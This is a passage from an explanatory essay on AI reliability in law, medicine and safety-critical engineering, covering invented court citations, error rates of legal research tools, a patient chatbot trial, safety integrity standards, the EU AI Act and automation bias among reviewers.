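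They reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect the specification, and its builders can deliberately overestimate dangers. If nobody knows which of several models is right, the guarantee can cover all of them. In the warehouse, the model could assume that people may walk towards the robot at up to 2 metres per second. Someone could then cover 2 metres while the robot stops, so it has to start braking when they are 3 metres away. The proof needs only a limit on how fast people move, so it doesn't require a theory of human behaviour.

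This works well for the robot, but more cautious assumptions make it less useful. If people might run at 8 metres per second, the robot has to brake 9 metres away and would hardly move in a busy warehouse. For an AI system that gives advice or negotiates, nobody knows of a comparable limit on what people might do in response. A model that included every possible reaction would rule out almost anything the system could write. The approach is therefore most promising where engineers can control the surroundings or physical limits are well understood.

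Another approach in the Singapore Consensus is to turn part of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code instead. This also has limits, which the document illustrates with a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket but not one for how she recognises her mother.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed for almost three years. ARIA originally planned to develop specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it announced that it would expand the tools instead, because leading AI systems had advanced so quickly. It said it still believed in the programme's vision, but it cancelled the part meant to develop a general-purpose way of building safeguarded AI systems.

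Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on tools for mathematical assurance and their application to cybersecurity. Software is easier to prove things about than a hospital or a city street, because its rules are already written in a formal language. ARIA doesn't give this as a reason for the change, but because of this difference, success in cybersecurity would leave the objection about modelling people largely unanswered.

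## Law, medicine and safety-critical machinery

Courts, hospitals and aircraft makers had ways of controlling errors long before language models existed. Courts hold a named person responsible for what a filing says. Medical regulators weigh a product's risks against its benefits for a stated use, and safety engineers work to keep dangerous failures below numerical limits. Evidence that satisfies one field may therefore be of little use in another.

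### Invented cases in court

In June 2023 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in Mata v. Avianca. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their submission cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

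Castel attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, then imported the full text of the invented decision and took a few days to remove it, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about such filings. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In the United States, about 60% of the cases involve people who represent themselves, and most of the rest involve lawyers.

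The quarterly number fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, though later discoveries may still raise the recent figures. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT in which the rate of invented citations didn't consistently decline. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Part of the fall may therefore be due to lawyers checking their filings more carefully.

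Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a California dispute over a Labrador in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm repeated them, and a judge signed an order containing them.

An invented citation can lose a case. In a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist, and he filed more invented citations after the court questioned the first ones. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026)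 reports that the court has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing anyone before it for two years.

Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's list in October. The list records a professional sanction in 116 of them. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

### Looking up a case and reading it

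Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives the company LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 documented errors. The table combines this breakdown with the checks recommended in Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) and adds a text search for quotations.

| Error | Share of documented errors | What catches it |
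|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but the filing misrepresents it | 26% | Reading the case |
| The quotation isn't in the decision | 20% | Searching the text of the decision |
| Another court has overturned the decision | Not counted | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The argument hurts the client | Not counted | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

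These shares include only the errors that someone noticed. Misread cases are harder to notice than invented ones, so their true share is probably higher.

Suppose a brief cites 60 cases. A program can look up all 60 in seconds, and the nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million. Such a lookup is close to a sound checker of whether a case exists, although it may flag a real case that is missing from the collection. But checking that all 60 cases support the points they are cited for takes 20 hours if each case takes 20 minutes to read.

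Lawyers sometimes correct only the errors that are easy to check. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, opposing counsel pointed out invented citations and quotations in a brief. The lawyers filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that they had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. The corrected brief still cited one decision to support a claim about managers' financial interests being aligned with their companies', although that decision concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit.

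Checking whether a cited decision supports a legal claim is hard to automate because "supports" is hard to specify. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited decision exists and supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings.

Courts don't set an acceptable error rate. Under Delaware's rule, which resembles the federal one, a person who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its arguments. Will held that lawyers can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program. Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026 and required filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

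A statistical guarantee is poorly suited to this duty. If each of a brief's 60 citations has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The other 45% of such briefs contain at least one wrong citation, and a lawyer who files one can't defend the error by pointing to the 99% average.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Some companies sell research tools that retrieve real legal documents and give them to a language model, and a few advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them, with questions and methods registered in advance. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The count includes answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support.

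Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other tools. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, such as refusals, to more than 60% of the questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were wrong, compared with about 44% for Westlaw's tool and at least 42% for Ask Practical Law AI.

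LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study behind these results predates Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. The newer tools aren't free of errors either. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief doesn't show how often this happens.

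In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and court decision that models mentioned in their essays. Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 made 681 such mentions, and 34.7% were wrong. The study reports an error rate of 66.9% for court decisions and 14.8% for laws. The difference may be because legal texts repeat the articles of a code far more often than they mention most individual decisions. Including the relevant laws in the prompt consistently reduced the errors.

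The legal AI company Harvey tested models on whole briefs, using court records from Free Law Project. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Looking up the citations would not catch any of these errors.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so each shows only how particular tools performed at one time. It names eDiscovery, the search through electronic documents for those relevant to a lawsuit, as one legal task with well-established ways of assessing reliability. Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents a program missed by checking a random sample of those it rejected.

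### Patients who ask a chatbot

A patient who takes bad advice may stay at home with a condition that needs an ambulance. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

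Participants imagined themselves in the scenarios. Some could consult one of three language models, while the control group could use whatever they would normally use, such as an internet search. Each participant chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with participants |
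|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% of those with a model named a relevant condition in their final answer, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and was significantly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

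In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out symptoms the model needed, and the participant later added some of them in only seven of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

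The participants then had to judge the models' suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant, as were only 38.7% of those the participants listed. If the participants chose only from the models' suggestions, they were about 1.2 times as likely to keep a relevant condition as an irrelevant one, so they provided very little check on the models.

The three models are now old, and a newer one may ask better questions. People who imagine a headache may also behave differently from people who have one. But the trial shows a weakness in how developers test medical models, because exam results didn't predict how well people did when using the models. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on matching exam questions than participants did with the models' help, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Simulated patients played by a language model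 also got better results than the human participants. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers conclude that current models aren't ready for direct patient care.

### What US medical regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot usually falls outside this definition, even though one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite. US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

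The FDA has no separate approval route for generative AI. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices in November 2024 and their use in mental health a year later. By the second meeting, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but no generative AI device for mental health.

The FDA's procedures suit devices with a narrow output. The maker of a program that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans can test it on scans with and without bleeding and report both error rates. A chatbot for patients has no short list of possible outputs. Its maker may also have built it on another company's model, and that model can change after the chatbot is approved. Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem, because its coverage guarantee is an average over all patients and may not hold for those with a rare disease.

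### Limits on dangerous failures

Safety engineers measure reliability numerically. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. For functions that act only occasionally, the standard uses the probability of dangerous failure on demand, which Zhao explains is the probability that the system can't perform its safety function when required. For functions that act often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

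| Level | Occasional use: dangerous failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

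The limits for occasional use look lenient because the safety function is needed only when the normal controls fail. If the boiler's controls let the pressure get too high once in 20 years, and the valve fails on one demand in 200 (within SIL 2), the boiler bursts about once in 4,000 years.

Some language models already fail on fewer than one in ten requests of a narrow kind, but this wouldn't qualify them for SIL 1, which also requires evidence about how engineers specified, designed and checked the system. Wrong answers also aren't always dangerous. Zhao separates reliability from safety because frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable without creating a hazard, while a rare error may kill someone.

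In aviation, the more severe a failure, the rarer it must be. Regulators of large passenger aircraft aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one major failure in 100,000. They also don't allow any single failure, however unlikely, to cause a catastrophe.

### How software earns approval

Regulators ask for evidence of how developers wrote and checked software instead of a measured failure rate, because no manufacturer can test software for billions of hours. US and European aviation regulators accept the standard DO-178C as a way to provide this evidence. Its strictest level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also account for any code that doesn't trace to a requirement, and other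 people must confirm much of the work.

One objective concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise each decision in the code. For example, if the software allows reverse thrust only when the pilot has pulled the lever and the wheels are either bearing weight or spinning, four tests are enough to meet the objective for that decision.

| Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reverse thrust |
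|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

For each condition, two of the tests differ only in that condition and give different results. For example, only the lever differs between the top two rows. The tests therefore show that every condition affects the result, and at least one test would fail if a programmer had left a condition out.

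Regulators accept this evidence as grounds for believing that few errors remain in the software, but it doesn't prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft designers add backups in case some errors remain.

Little of this carries over to a neural network. No requirement corresponds to a particular parameter, so nobody can trace one to the other. Exercising every decision in the code doesn't help much either. A neuron that computes max(0, x) contains one decision, and a modest set of tests may trigger both outcomes in nearly every neuron without showing that the network's output is right.

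### What safety bodies say about learned components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, is more permissive. It divides AI components into those for which existing safety standards are enough, those for which additional methods could fill the gaps, and those for which no known methods would. An open-ended language model would most plausibly belong to the last category.

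The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists a person or works alongside one. Developers have to define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. The developers of a program that finds the runway in a camera image can do this by listing altitudes, weather and runway types, but a chatbot that accepts any sentence has no similar limits on its input. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes components that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses.

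In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

A model can still be part of a safe system if a simpler component can override it. Suppose a language model proposes temperature settings for a boiler to save fuel. A conventional controller rejects any setting outside fixed limits, and a valve shuts off the fuel if the pressure gets too high. The safety case then depends on the controller and the valve, which engineers can check by established methods, and a bad proposal only wastes fuel. This requires that the limits exclude every dangerous setting and that the valve not depend on anything the model can change. Zhao argues more generally that the reliability an operator needs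 from a model depends on the whole system, including its safeguards and how it recovers from errors.

### The accuracy duty in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it doesn't give a figure. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. A stated accuracy of 95% applies to a buyer only if the provider's test cases resemble the cases the buyer will use the system for.

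The Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, but not if it is a research tool for lawyers. The duty was due to start in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

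Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, criticise the emphasis on accuracy in this and other EU laws. They argue that users check a more accurate system less because it seems more authoritative, and call this the "accuracy paradox". As a hypothetical example, if a model is wrong in 10% of its answers and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 2% of the answers are wrong and get through. If a better model is wrong in only 4%, but the reviewers relax and catch just 40% of the errors, 2.4% get through. Li and colleagues don't oppose better accuracy, but they want regulators to consider how people use the answers as well. Article 14 of the Act partly does this by requiring human oversight and asking providers to make overseers aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system.

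### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

Law, medicine and the AI Act all rely on a person to catch the machine's errors, but controlled studies show that even experts often miss them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays to classify, together with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. The least experienced therefore followed wrong suggestions at most 80% of the time and the most experienced at most 54%, since some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong category.

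Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In their randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small, and models rarely make mistakes in half of all cases, but the result suggests that training alone doesn't prevent over-reliance.

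Reviewers can also reject good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Another study they cite found the same pattern for radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI system.

Court cases show how reviews fail outside experiments. The lawyer in the trademark dispute had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The filing contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. Judges have made similar errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations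 Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing a nonexistent precedent and statements from fictitious people, after a clerk had used an AI tool. In October an appeals court overturned a later injunction by the same judge and gave the case to another judge.

In each of these cases, someone looked at fluent text without comparing it with a source. A review is more likely to catch errors if the reviewer has to open the cited case, or write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's. An operator can measure how well reviewers do by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted errors, her estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, and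 any that reviewers miss must not reach a court or a patient.

### Human experts make mistakes too

We don't ask anyone in these professions for a formal guarantee, and nobody has a proof that a doctor's next diagnosis will be right. The doctors in Pakistan lost about 15% of the possible points even with correct advice available. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the available experts, rejecting it because it has no guarantee could harm more people than accepting it. This objection to requiring a guarantee is sound but incomplete.

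But we know more about how people fail. A doctor who passes a demanding exam can usually also talk to a patient, because people tend to acquire the two abilities together. The Oxford trial suggests that we can't assume the same of language models, because their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. Courts had also adapted to human errors. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers expected their opponents to spin or even lie about the record, but that citing a case that doesn't exist was "basically unheard of" until a few years ago. The opposing firm in the dispute over the Labrador was probably not looking for invented cases.

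Professionals are also liable for their mistakes, which gives them a reason to check their work and lets clients sue them. A model can't pay damages or lose a licence, but the company that uses it can. Li and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him. But liability doesn't make an answer correct, and it can fall on the wrong person, as in the trademark dispute, where the client lost the case because of his lawyer's citations.

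People probably share errors less often than models do. A thousand doctors make partly different mistakes, and a second opinion can catch some of them. If all the doctors consult the same model, a single flaw can affect all their patients, and other companies' models share many of its errors. People share errors too, as programmers do on difficult cases, so the difference is one of degree. It matters most when one model serves millions of people.

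The comparison also depends on what someone would do without the model. Hicks notes that many people represent themselves in court because they can't get a lawyer. Comparing the model with a good lawyer is therefore unfair. But in the Oxford trial, people without a language model, who used search engines and their own knowledge, did at least as well as those with one.

### Uses that remain sensible

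Language models remain useful in all three fields for work that someone can check before it does harm. A lawyer can ask one for search terms, cases to read or the arguments the other side is likely to make. If the model invents a case, she wastes a minute looking for it in a database, while a good lead may save her hours. She still has to read each decision she cites, so the model saves her time finding cases but not checking them. In eDiscovery, reviewers can check a sample of the results to see whether they are good enough.

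A doctor can ask a language model for conditions she hasn't considered, and rule out the wrong ones by examining the patient or ordering a test. The studies of over-reliance suggest she should write down her own diagnosis before asking. Bean and colleagues also cite research in which reviewers rated clinical documents written by language models as equal to or better than doctors' own. A doctor who saw the patient is well placed to correct such a draft, though she has to check for omissions as well as errors.

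Engineers can use models away from the running machine, for example to propose hazards that a safety analysis has missed, to draft test cases or to write code. The code has to pass the same reviews, tests and proofs as human-written code. A list of hazards is harder to check for completeness, so a model's list should add to the engineers' own rather than replace it.
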